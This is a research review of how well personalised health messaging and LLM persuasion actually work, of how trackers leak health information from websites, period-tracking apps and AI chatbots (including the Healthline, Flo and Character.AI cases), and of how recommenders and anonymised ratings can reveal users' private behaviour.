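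In *Effectiveness of Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Depression, Anxiety, Stress, and Well-Being*, a 2025 meta-analysis of programmes on sleep, diet and exercise, the pooled effect on mental health was 0.28 both for the 24 programmes that adapted to the individual and for the 11 that did not. This doesn't prove that adapting is useless, because nobody randomly assigned people to one type of programme or the other. The 11 non-adaptive programmes also had only about 1,500 participants in total, so their true effect could lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.51.

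An older review, *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)*, is at the other extreme. It covers programmes that use phones and sensors to offer help when a person needs it, and reports a difference of 1.65 from a waiting list and 0.89 from other treatments. Comparing the programmes with other treatments instead of a waiting list again cuts the effect by nearly half, but even 0.89 is more than five times what tailored exercise messages achieved against general information. That figure is hard to believe, because the review also reports that people using these programmes improved by only 0.79 on average. If both figures came from the same studies, people given the other treatments would have got slightly worse. They come from different studies, which is a good reason not to treat either as a general fact about well-timed messages.

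Single trials can mislead too, particularly when researchers look at each group separately. *Effectiveness of a tailored communication intervention to improve physical activity* (2024) reports a year-long trial in which patients with high blood pressure got tailored printed messages, general ones or none. It emphasises that patients who got tailored messages became more active, but the differences between the three groups were not significant. People who join an exercise trial may become more active whatever messages they get, so only the difference between groups can show what the tailoring did.

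### Walkers in Seoul

In *Personalized Mobile App–Based Messaging and Step Tracking for Improving Walking Behavior*, Jang and Sohn (2026) randomised 174 adults in Seoul to two groups that were treated nearly alike except for personalised messages. For 12 weeks, everyone had a goal of 25,000 steps a week, an app that counted their steps, weekly general health information and a small payment for each week they reached the goal. One group of 87 also got a message each Friday that used their name and depended on how far they had walked from Monday to Wednesday. People who had already reached the goal were congratulated, while those less than halfway there got suggestions such as a five-minute stroll after meals.

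In an average week, 87 per cent of each group reached the goal of 25,000 steps. The goal was easy, so the personalised messages had little room to improve on that. In the first week, participants averaged between 57,000 and 61,000 steps, more than twice what they needed. Total steps are a better test, and they fell in both groups over the 12 weeks. The fall was larger with the personalised messages (about 8,200 steps a week, compared with 6,100), but chance could explain the difference.

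Jang and Sohn's main positive finding is that, at any given time, people who received personalised messages were a third less likely to miss the goal two weeks in a row for the first time (hazard ratio 0.67, 0.52 to 0.86). They take this as a sign that the messages made people more resilient.

The counts behind the ratio don't seem to show a reduction of a third. With the messages, 23 of 67 people (34 per cent) had a lapse, compared with 27 of 74 (36 per cent) without them. The average time before the first lapse was 4.9 weeks with the messages and 4.7 without. Since the study had step counts for all 141 people for all 12 weeks, these shares imply a hazard ratio of about 0.93. The confidence interval is also suspiciously narrow. With 50 lapses, an interval around 0.67 should run from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, and an interval as narrow as the published one would normally require more than 200 lapses.

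The analysis also left out 33 people whose phones recorded no steps in the first week, 20 from the group with personalised messages and 13 from the other. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, because those removed from one may differ from those removed from the other. When Jang and Sohn included all 174 people and estimated the missing data, the hazard ratio was still 0.67, but the interval widened to between 0.29 and 1.58. If we instead count everyone who never started as having lapsed, 43 of 87 people lapsed with the messages and 40 of 87 without.

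The researchers calculated that they needed 200 people in each group to detect a small effect, but they had fewer than half that. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit. Its estimate for reaching the weekly goal is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. But the claim about resilience rests on one of three primary outcomes, in a trial they registered retrospectively, and it no longer holds when the analysis includes the missing participants.

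### Messages for seven kinds of people in Japan

Most of these trials matched messages to individuals, but in *Development of a new segmentation algorithm for "precontemplation" stage in lifestyle change*, Hirai, Tanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote one message for each of seven groups. Precontemplation is the first of the stages of change, and they suspected that people in it are reluctant for different reasons, such as being too busy or always putting things off. They surveyed 1,125 middle-aged Japanese adults at risk of diseases such as diabetes and used a clustering program to sort the answers into seven segments.

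They then recruited 4,900 people, aiming for 700 in each segment, and randomly showed each person one of the seven messages. Most people therefore read a message written for another segment, so the researchers could test whether people respond best to their own segment's message. The study had no general message for comparison, so it could not test whether seven messages work better than one good one for everybody.

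The two segments that responded most strongly to targeted messages were busy people who were aware of their risks and people who felt their health was under threat, with standardised differences between 0.28 and 0.35. The segment that resisted and put off improvement hardly responded, except to messages about what they could gain from specific actions. The researchers measured how ready people said they were to change and what they intended to do. They did not check whether anyone ate or exercised differently, and intentions are much easier to change than habits.

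The main statistical result is that the segments differed in how strongly they responded, which accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation. That could happen even if all seven messages were interchangeable, because some people are easier to motivate. To justify writing separate messages, the study would have to show that each segment responded better to its own message than to the others. The messages also overlapped a good deal. Those for anxious people and for busy people who couldn't picture their future both recommended vegetables, healthier drinks, stairs and less time on the phone before bed.

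The segments would also be hard to use in practice. The full classification relied on 26 variables, so the team developed a nine-question version for everyday use, but the two agreed only 50.7 per cent of the time. About half of the people sorted by the shorter version would get a message meant for a different segment.

Hirai and colleagues support their approach with a meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests, which found that messages matched to people's motives are more persuasive. The advantage was largest over messages that conflicted with people's motives, so some of it may arise because a bad match makes a message less persuasive.

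### Does personal data make a language model more persuasive?

The most widely quoted result on this question comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Some of the persuaders, both human and AI, had demographic facts about their opponents. The headline finding was that personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent.

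But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the 81.2 per cent figure as a comparison between GPT-4 with personal data and human persuaders without it, so both the persuader and the information differed. If each side would otherwise have an even chance, an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds gives GPT-4 a 64.4 per cent chance, the other figure people often quote from Salvi and colleagues' study. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues ran both versions, but the 81.2 per cent is not the difference between them.

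Other researchers found much smaller benefits from personalisation. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of their studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, and that fitting its arguments to the reader added little on average. Argyle and colleagues, using the older GPT-3, changed people's attitudes with generated messages, but personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-written general one. These studies compared personalised messages with a strong general message, which is a harder test than comparing them with a human opponent who knows nothing about the reader.

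Experiments by Meguellati and colleagues suggest that good writing may matter more than personal data. In the first, 400 people chose between adverts fitted to their personality, some written by a language model and some by people. They chose the model's adverts 51.1 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people chose between adverts built on general techniques, such as appeals to authority, and picked the model's 59.1 per cent of the time. At least for these adverts, the model's advantage over human writers didn't depend on knowing anything about the reader. However, the two experiments differed in other ways too, and neither compared a personalised advert with a general one.

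Whether a model persuades better than a person is a separate question from whether personal data helps, though people often confuse the two. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares models with people across seven studies and 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02, practically zero, though it varied a lot between studies. Only one of the 12 estimates, the one from Salvi and colleagues, came from a model with personal data.

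Dalmiere and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 835 Americans read texts about ten political and social questions on which people in Salvi and colleagues' debates had changed their minds most. GPT-4's texts, personalised to each reader's profile, changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A small model that the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments did better than an earlier version without that training, although both had the readers' profiles. No group read unpersonalised texts by GPT-4, so the experiment can't show what the profiles added, but it does show that a capable model with personal data can fail to persuade.

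### Personality and a flu vaccine

Matz and colleagues (2024) obtained some of the most positive results for personalised text. In four studies with 1,788 participants, on topics that included exercise, ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. The studies mostly measured how persuasive people found a message and, for some products, how much they would pay.

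Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tried a similar method in China and found it much less reliable. The first of three experiments in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* had 189 usable participants. GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness to new experience, and for people high or low in conscientiousness. Participants compared each pair of messages without knowing which was meant for them. Matching the message to the reader's personality helped in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, when conscientious people read about the vaccine. The effect there was fairly large (0.64 to 0.72), and it held for how willing they said they were to get vaccinated.

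Xu and colleagues thought the problem was that matching the messages to personality had also changed their content. The watch advert for open-minded people called it "a timepiece of art", whereas the one for traditional people mentioned payments and health data. Someone who preferred the second might just have wanted to know what the watch did. In two later experiments, the researchers gave the model a fixed list of core features to include and let it vary only the style, and the benefits of matching became more consistent. This matters especially for health messages, because a model told to suit the reader's personality could leave out the reason for having the vaccine.

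Participants also had preferences unrelated to their personality. Both open-minded and traditional readers strongly preferred the down-to-earth message about the vaccine. On this evidence, a clinic should send everyone that message, because choosing messages by patients' openness would give half of them the less popular version.

### Ten cents for charity

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) included all the comparisons missing from the other experiments with language models. They showed Americans six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5. One post from each source was general, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, and one was tailored to somebody quite different. For example, a young, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for older,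 non-religious, left-wing women. Readers could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than general ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts drew donations of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for general posts and about the same, 11.0 per cent, for falsely personalised ones. Correct personalisation raised about a quarter of a cent more per post.

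It isn't clear why the results changed. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human ones were new. Behavioural science students wrote the first set for all kinds of readers. Members of the public wrote the second set for people like themselves, with a cash prize for those whose posts raised the most. They may have known better what would move their readers, but the advantage of personalised posts was not clearly larger for human writing than for the model's, so the change could equally be due to chance. The first result was also somewhat fragile, because the overall effect of personalisation was no longer significant (P = .069) when the researchers looked at how each donor divided what they gave.

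Readers' ratings of the model's posts were more consistent. In the second experiment, its general posts averaged 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalised posts 4.93 and its falsely personalised posts 4.55. A system that guesses people's profiles from their clicks or chats will sometimes guess wrong, and on these results it would risk losing about 0.4 points with no gain when it guesses right. However, most of the false profiles reversed every characteristic at once, and an error about age alone would probably lower ratings less.

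### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are less contradictory than the headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Topic | Format | Personal data | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Politics and society | Debate | Demographic facts | Opinions | Better than people without data |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Politics and society | Text to read | Individual profile | Opinions | No better than neutral text |
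| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | Vaccine, smartwatch | Short advert | One personality trait | Ratings | Better than the opposite message in one case of four |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Cancer charities | Short post | Age, sex, politics, religion | Donations | No better than a general post |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Cancer charities | Short post | Age, sex, politics, religion | Donations | Slightly better than a general post |

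Format is probably part of the explanation. In a debate, a model gets more information about its opponent with every reply and can answer the objection he has just raised. A text can only address objections that were anticipated when it was written. Caffier and colleagues mention a study in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. These conversations were more personal than an advert written for a religious man over 55, but they don't show how much a stored profile would add, because a model can respond to what a person says without any prior information about him.

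The kind of data matters for a similar reason. John's age and sex, for instance, did not reveal his fear of gaining weight. Most of these experiments gave the model broad characteristics such as age or political leaning, which may be only weakly related to the question at hand, and the model may then fill the gap with stereotypes. A null result with demographic data therefore does not show that a person's own account of their difficulties is equally useless.

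The choice of comparison can exaggerate the benefit of personalising chatbot conversations, as it does in trials of emails. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after an unpersonalised one. The unpersonalised conversation was about a different topic, so the extra donations may have come from discussing charity rather than from personalisation.

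Very few of these results concern health. Four of the 12 estimates in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis do, but none of those four used personal data. Caffier and colleagues' experiments involved cancer charities, but donating two cents is very different from quitting smoking. The remaining health results come from the exercise messages in Matz and colleagues' studies and the flu vaccine messages in Xu and colleagues', where conscientious people said that a matched message made them more inclined to get vaccinated. The researchers did not check whether any of them were later vaccinated.

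## Who receives the health information that clicks and chats reveal?

A personalised message can expose the person who receives it even if it doesn't change their behaviour, because the data used to personalise it often reaches other companies. Many health websites, apps and chatbots contain trackers, pieces of code that send data about users' activity to an outside company, often one that sells advertising.

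### What one page view gives away

Suppose a reader named Ruth opens an article about multiple sclerosis (MS) titled "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?" Her browser requests the page from the health website, and the page's code makes the browser fetch a script, a short program, from an advertising company. Advertisers call such a script a pixel, after the invisible one-pixel images that once did the same job.

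The script runs inside the page, so it can read the page's title and address. It sends both to the advertising company, along with an identifier from a cookie. The company may have placed that cookie in Ruth's browser weeks earlier, when she was looking at shoes on another site. An invented request might contain:

| Part of the request | Value | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next? | Infer an illness |
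| Page address | healthsite.example/ms/new-diagnosis | See which site she is using |
| Previous page | Search engine | See how she got there |
| Cookie identifier | 7f3a91 | Find her existing profile |

The company looks up the identifier and adds multiple sclerosis to Ruth's profile. It can then show her adverts for MS drugs on other sites where it sells space, without knowing her name.

A company that receives this information may soon learn who Ruth is. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) describes trackers that also copy the email address a visitor types into a form. Some send the address as a hash, a code calculated from it. The code is hard to reverse, but the same address always gives the same code, so any company that already has Ruth's address can calculate the hash itself and find the match.

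The MS article's title alone suggests a diagnosis because it addresses people who have just received one, whereas "12 High Carb Foods That Are Incredibly Healthy" could interest anyone. Some readers of the MS article will be relatives or students, but an advertiser doesn't need to be right about every reader. In the earlier invented example, patients made up 0.5 per cent of a website's visitors and a third of those who opened an article for the newly diagnosed. A drug company would reach about 67 times as many patients per advert by choosing those readers over all visitors. The company has either learned something private about Ruth or added an illness she doesn't have to her profile.

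### Healthline's readers

The article is real and appeared on Healthline.com, an American medical website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the site's owner, Healthline Media, of sharing the article's title with advertising companies, along with others such as "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know." The company agreed to pay $1.55 million, and the settlement became final on 28 July 2025, according to Goodwin's *CA AG's $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025).

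Healthline's privacy policy arguably covered this sharing in general terms. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Bonta considered that the disclosures went beyond what readers expected or knew about. He distinguished articles that implied a diagnosis from those of general interest.

Healthline sent identifiers and browsing data to more than a dozen other companies even after readers had opted out of the sharing. Its cookie banner also left advertising cookies on when people rejected them, according to the trade publication HIPAA Journal. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that Healthline told the attorney general that the contractor handling its privacy controls might not have found and blocked every tracker. If so, Healthline did not know everywhere its readers' data was going.

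To follow the data further, one of the investigators read about Crohn's disease on the site. The investigator then saw adverts for Crohn's treatments on streaming television, and a data broker's profile later contained the entry "IBS/Crohn's Disease". PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, notes that this does not establish that reading the pages led to the adverts or the entry. The investigators would have needed to compare the results with those for a similar profile that was never used to visit the Crohn's pages. The test still plausibly illustrates how a page title can reach advertisers and data brokers.

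Healthline settled, so no trial tested the allegations. The company also agreed to review its privacy practices every year for three years (HSF Kramer, 2025). Greenberg Traurig's *California CCPA Settlement* calls the case the first in which an American privacy regulator fined a company for disclosing sensitive information that others could infer, rather than explicit health information.

### Answers typed into a period tracker

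Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, answered questions about their cycles and whether they were pregnant. According to the lawsuit they later brought, Flo had promised not to disclose their answers but gave Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry access to them. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) describes how the data reached these companies.

Flo's developers had built the other companies' software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code for measuring how people use an app, into Flo. These kits can report "custom events", which the app's developers define and name. If an app sends an event called, say, "pregnancy_week_chosen" whenever someone fills in that field, the recipient can infer from the name alone that the user is probably pregnant.

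Google and Flurry agreed to settle before the trial began on 21 July 2025, and Flo settled during it, on 31 July. The next day, the jury found that Meta, the only remaining defendant, had violated California's wiretapping law by in effect eavesdropping on Flo's users without their consent.

Meta argued that its terms forbade developers to send it sensitive health data. This defence has some force, because Flo's developers chose which events to send and what to call them. But a contract between Meta and Flo does not stop the data from arriving, and Flo's users had no say in it. According to their lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow, the plaintiffs also argued that Meta had used the information to strengthen its advertising business. MLex's *Jury's privacy verdict against Meta over health app data upheld* (2025) reports that Judge James Donato refused in September 2025 to overturn the verdict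 or grant a new trial.

The verdict did not set damages. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs asked for $5,000 for each of the Californian users they represented. Their lawyer estimated that 1.6 million people might claim, which would bring the total to $8 billion. At a hearing on 30 September 2025, Donato signalled that he favoured the plaintiffs' plan but did not rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). Meta was by then preparing an appeal, according to Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025).

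The settlements with the other defendants total $59.5 million. Users had until 15 October 2026 to claim a share, and the court scheduled a hearing on the settlements for 29 October.

### How common are trackers on health sites?

Other health services besides Healthline and Flo also use outside companies' code. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested seven chatbots for health and emotional support. Each prompt set off an average of 169 requests to other servers, 70 of which (about 41 per cent) went to trackers.

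Studies have found trackers on almost every American hospital website. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that 96 of 100 hospital websites sent information about visitors to other companies. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues found the same on 98.6 per cent of 3,747 hospital websites. In 2022, the news organisation The Markup checked the websites of 100 leading hospitals and found that on 33 of them, Meta's pixel sent data to Facebook when someone clicked a button to book an appointment.

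The Markup's smaller number is in some ways the most worrying, because it concerns what people did and not just whether a tracker was there. A tracker on the booking page for a cancer specialist reveals much more than one on a hospital's home page, which may show only that someone looked up the visiting hours. Researchers have to look at what each request contains to assess the risk, as the most recent studies of chatbots have done.

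### When the page title summarises a conversation

In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave to email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot.

Trackers designed for shopping websites can collect summaries of people's conversations with chatbots. These trackers record page titles, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot generates a title for each conversation that summarises what the user asked, so that the user can find it again. Many chatbots also use it as the title of the web page, so the tracker will collect it even if nobody intended it to.

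Three research teams published measurements in 2026 of who receives the information that chats reveal. They typed prepared prompts into chatbots, recorded what the browser sent, and searched the recordings for the prompts, titles and account details.

| Study | Services | Prompts | What reached other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 | Dentists, weather; anxiety on health chatbots | Titles from 21, full prompts from nine |
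| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 | A medical condition | Links, titles, prompts or screenshots from six websites |
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 | "Pregnancy test near me" | Conversation text from three, links or identifiers from 15 |

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study that circulated in September 2026, covers nine of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found that all nine used at least one advertising or tracking service, and they identified 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on information derived from conversations, often with an identifier that could link it to a person.

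These headline figures combine leaks of very different seriousness. Cornelißen (2026) breaks them down in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*. Three websites sent conversation titles to outside companies, including Meta and TikTok, and five sent the conversation's web address. Only Grok sent prompts and screenshots, and it did so when a user shared a chat. ChatGPT and Claude sent a conversation's identifying number to Datadog, a company that monitors software for faults. The number reveals much less than the text, but it is enough to reconstruct the conversation's address.

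Grok's conversations were public by default, so anyone with a conversation's web address could read the whole exchange, including a tracking company that had received the address. LeakyLM, the website where the team published its first results, describes such access as a possibility. The researchers also placed test links inside Grok conversations, and visitors from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries opened them. Somebody, or more likely some software, had read the conversations, but the visits don't show that Meta or TikTok was responsible.

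Rejecting cookies helped only partly. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8 per cent of the outside services stayed active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies. An active service may receive nothing about the conversation, so this doesn't mean that four-fifths of the leaks continued. Cornelißen reports, more usefully, that trackers kept collecting data at four of the nine chatbots. Claude, which was not one of the four, forwarded events to 11 advertising platforms if the user accepted all cookies, but stopped if the user refused. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference at any of the nine.

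Blocking software can't stop everything either. It keeps the browser from contacting an advertising company, but Claude and Grok sent some data to their own servers, which passed it on to the company.

### Which health chatbots leaked?

Bekos and colleagues also tested many smaller services. Their totals of 21 services leaking titles and nine leaking prompts are slightly too high because they list the chatbot iAsk twice, once as a study aid and once as a companion for emotional support. Counting it once gives 20 and eight, which hardly affects the finding that about half of the 42 services sent titles to trackers.

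Of the seven health services that Bekos and colleagues tested, only iAsk's companion mode appears in their list of leaks, although they write that "health chatbot platforms" leaked prompts such as "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". The companion mode sent Google the title, the full prompt and the user's unhashed email address. That is a serious failure, but on this evidence the other six services used trackers heavily without passing on what people had typed.

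The researchers also checked whether the recipients could tell whose conversation they had. Thirteen of the 25 general chatbots leaked conversation titles, and 11 of these also sent the user's email address to a tracker. For eight of those 11, the same company received both the title and the address. In six cases, the two arrived in the same request or with the same identifier, so the company could easily link them. In the other two, it would have had to rely on clues such as the user's internet address.

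Some of the leaks came from design details that users would never notice. The search chatbot You.com put the user's question in the page's address, which trackers routinely collect. Each prompt sent the question to Google in an average of 92 requests. Other chatbots created a conversation's title too late for trackers to collect it the first time, but sent it when the user reopened the conversation. All nine chatbots that the researchers examined in this way leaked when someone reopened a chat, compared with six when someone sent a prompt. A company that tested only the first prompt could wrongly conclude that its chatbot was safe.

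Bekos and colleagues ran each test once per account, from the eastern United States, and accepted all cookies. Their results show what can happen to a user who accepts all cookies, not how often it happens to users in general. The leaks can be fixed. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study, and TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its settings after the researchers reported the problem.

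### Recordings of the screen

Some trackers collect the conversation itself, not just the title that summarises it. Session replay tools record what appears on a page so that designers can watch how people use it, and on a chatbot's page that includes the conversation.

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found that three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text to Clarity, Microsoft's session replay service. Clarity received the question about pregnancy tests, part of the answer, and the user's name and email address, which were visible on the screen. All three companies' privacy policies named some data recipients but left out Clarity. Genspark also sent the whole question to Google Maps to show a map. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark could have looked up the places on its own server and sent Google only the coordinates.

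Three of the 20 chatbots, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted no outside companies. But Gemini belongs to Google and Meta AI to Meta, which are among the largest advertising companies, so a conversation can reach an advertising business without leaving the company. Jazlan and colleagues did not count Google's own tracking on Gemini as outside tracking, whereas Oliveira and colleagues did. This helps to explain why Jazlan's team found some chatbots with no outside trackers, while Oliveira's found advertising or tracking services in every chatbot it tested.

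Seven of the chatbots offered private modes, which protected users much better than the cookie banners in the other study. No titles, text or personal details reached an outside company in any private session. The companies present these modes mainly as a way to keep chats out of the history and training data, so people worried about trackers may not realise that the modes help. One session per chatbot is limited evidence that the protection is reliable.

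### What OpenAI promises about medical records

OpenAI now invites people to share their medical records as well as their questions. It announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and began offering it to American adults in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users of the service, now called Health in ChatGPT, can connect medical records and data from Apple's health app for the chatbot to use in its answers.

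OpenAI's promises about this data differ between its documents. On a help page that appears to describe an earlier version, it promised not to use Health information, including conversations, memory and files, for adverts or to train its foundation models. The promise in its health privacy policy is narrower. OpenAI will not use data synced from connected accounts to train its models or target adverts, but it may use conversations that refer to that data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

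Suppose John connects his medical records and asks, "Why is my cholesterol 6.8?" Under the narrower promise, OpenAI cannot train on the lab report, but it may be able to train on his question, which contains the result. He can prevent this by turning off model improvement in the settings.

Critics object mainly to the lack of law behind the promises. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, binds health care providers and insurers but not a company like OpenAI. HIPAA protects a report held by a hospital, but not the copy a patient gives to ChatGPT. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that OpenAI is bound only by its own disclosures and promises. Those promises are easier for a company to change than the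 law that binds a hospital.

It is also hard to say how well the separate space protects people from trackers, because all three teams ran their main tests on chatbots before the July launch. The protections for Health don't apply when people ask about their symptoms in an ordinary chat, although ChatGPT may offer to move the conversation into Health.

### Adverts beside the conversation

Until recently, most chatbot companies had little reason to share data with advertisers, but ChatGPT and Copilot now show adverts. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI worked with the advertising company Criteo on a trial for free users in the United States in early 2026.

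Advertisers want conversation data to choose adverts that suit the person or the subject under discussion, which is called targeting. They also want it for conversion tracking, which is finding out whether someone who saw an advert later bought the product. Conversion tracking usually requires a tracker on the advertiser's own site that reports the purchase, so that the advertising company can match it with the advert.

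Companies that use conversations to target adverts have said they will leave out health. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said adverts would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics. It also said it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose adverts on Facebook and Instagram, but would exclude what people said about their health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

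These exclusions are useful, but how useful they are depends on which questions the company's software classifies as health. If John asks for a filling, low-calorie dinner because he has stopped smoking, the software could classify his question as health or cooking. If it classifies the question as cooking, he may see an advert for diet meals. The same problem arises when someone asks for shoes that don't hurt, or for a quiet hotel because she can't sleep.

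An advertiser can also learn what a user was discussing even if OpenAI keeps its promise not to show it the conversation. Suppose a company's advert appears only in chats about low-calorie cooking. When John clicks on it, the company can infer that he was discussing that topic. If he then buys something from its website, the company can link the topic to his name and address.

### Selling the company that holds the chats

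Trackers usually receive fragments of a conversation, but anyone who buys the company running the chatbot may get all of it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

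Character.AI's archive probably contains a lot of health information, even though the company is not a health service. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) mentions allegations that its chatbots discussed self-harm with minors. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Their concerns included chatbots that posed as doctors. Users who believed they were talking to a doctor would have had good reason to describe their symptoms in full.

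Later in October, 39 states, the District of Columbia and the government official who oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who would tell the court which data the company could sell and on what terms. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it to, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

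By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plans for Character.AI users' data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that they argued the company had promised its users never to sell the data. The chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be auctioned, and the only publicly named bidder had existed for one day when the company selected it.

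Both sides could be describing the same policy accurately, because many companies promise not to sell personal data in the ordinary course of business but reserve the right to hand it over if someone buys the company. A user who reads the promise may not notice the exception, or may not expect it to matter while the company is doing well. The users' conversations may then end up with a buyer they don't know.

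In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that a buyer had won with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service will keep running and users' data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A sale on those terms should keep many children's chats from the buyer. But the company can hold back only the accounts it knows belong to children, so the buyer could still receive the conversations of a 15-year-old who gave a false age when she signed up.

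## Can a recommender give away its users' secrets, and can that be prevented?

Trackers reveal what people do by sending records of it to other companies. A recommender can reveal it without sending any records, because it uses what some people did to choose what to show others. When one member's behaviour changes, the recommendations other members see may change too.

### A list that changes overnight

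Imagine a small support forum for people with long-term illnesses. Each page has a public list headed "People like you also read". Daniel posts under his own name and has commented on three little-read pages, about night shifts, travelling with medicines and a rare skin condition. A colleague who knows this saves those pages' lists every evening. One day, an article for people newly diagnosed with HIV appears on all three lists, and the colleague concludes that Daniel has read it.

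Suppose the forum ranks pages by cosine similarity, which divides the number of readers two pages share by the square root of the product of their readerships. The page on night shifts has 15 readers, including Daniel. The HIV article had 24, none of whom had read about night shifts, so the similarity was zero. Once Daniel opens the article, it becomes

1 ÷ √(15 × 25) ≈ 0.052,

which could be enough for a place on the list. On a large site, the two pages might have 1,500 and 2,500 readers and share 300 of them. One more shared reader would then raise the similarity only from 0.1549 to 0.1554, and nobody would notice.

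Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, tried this attack on real websites in 2011. On LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, they followed three very active users for four months, starting with 200 of each user's books. Their program watched the lists of related books for a new title that rose on many of them at once. It named six further books per user when set to be cautious, of which 90 per cent were correct, and 58 per user when set to name more, of which half were correct.

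Many of the errors came from other accounts that held all the same books, such as those of public libraries. On Daniel's forum, a moderator who reads everything could cause the same change to the lists, so the colleague may be wrong about him.

This attack misses most behaviour. Calandrino and colleagues also simulated a shop's recommender with the film ratings of 10,000 Netflix customers. They assumed the attacker already knew half of each customer's ratings, covering at least 100 films. At 90 per cent accuracy, the attack recovered only 4.5 per cent of these customers' new ratings. However, the films it recovered tended to be obscure, and a recommender would not have predicted most of them for that customer. On a health site, the obscure pages are often about rare or stigmatised illnesses.

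Recommendations can also expose people when nobody is attacking the system. In 2016 a psychiatrist learned that Facebook was suggesting her patients to one another as friends. Fortune (2016) reported that her patients included people with serious diseases or suicidal tendencies. The obvious explanation was that Facebook had used her telephone contacts to guess that the patients were connected, but the company would neither confirm nor deny this.

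### Finding people in ratings without names

In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, so that researchers could compete for a million-dollar prize for better film recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, worked out how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. Two ratings were enough for 68 per cent of records if the dates were right to within three days.

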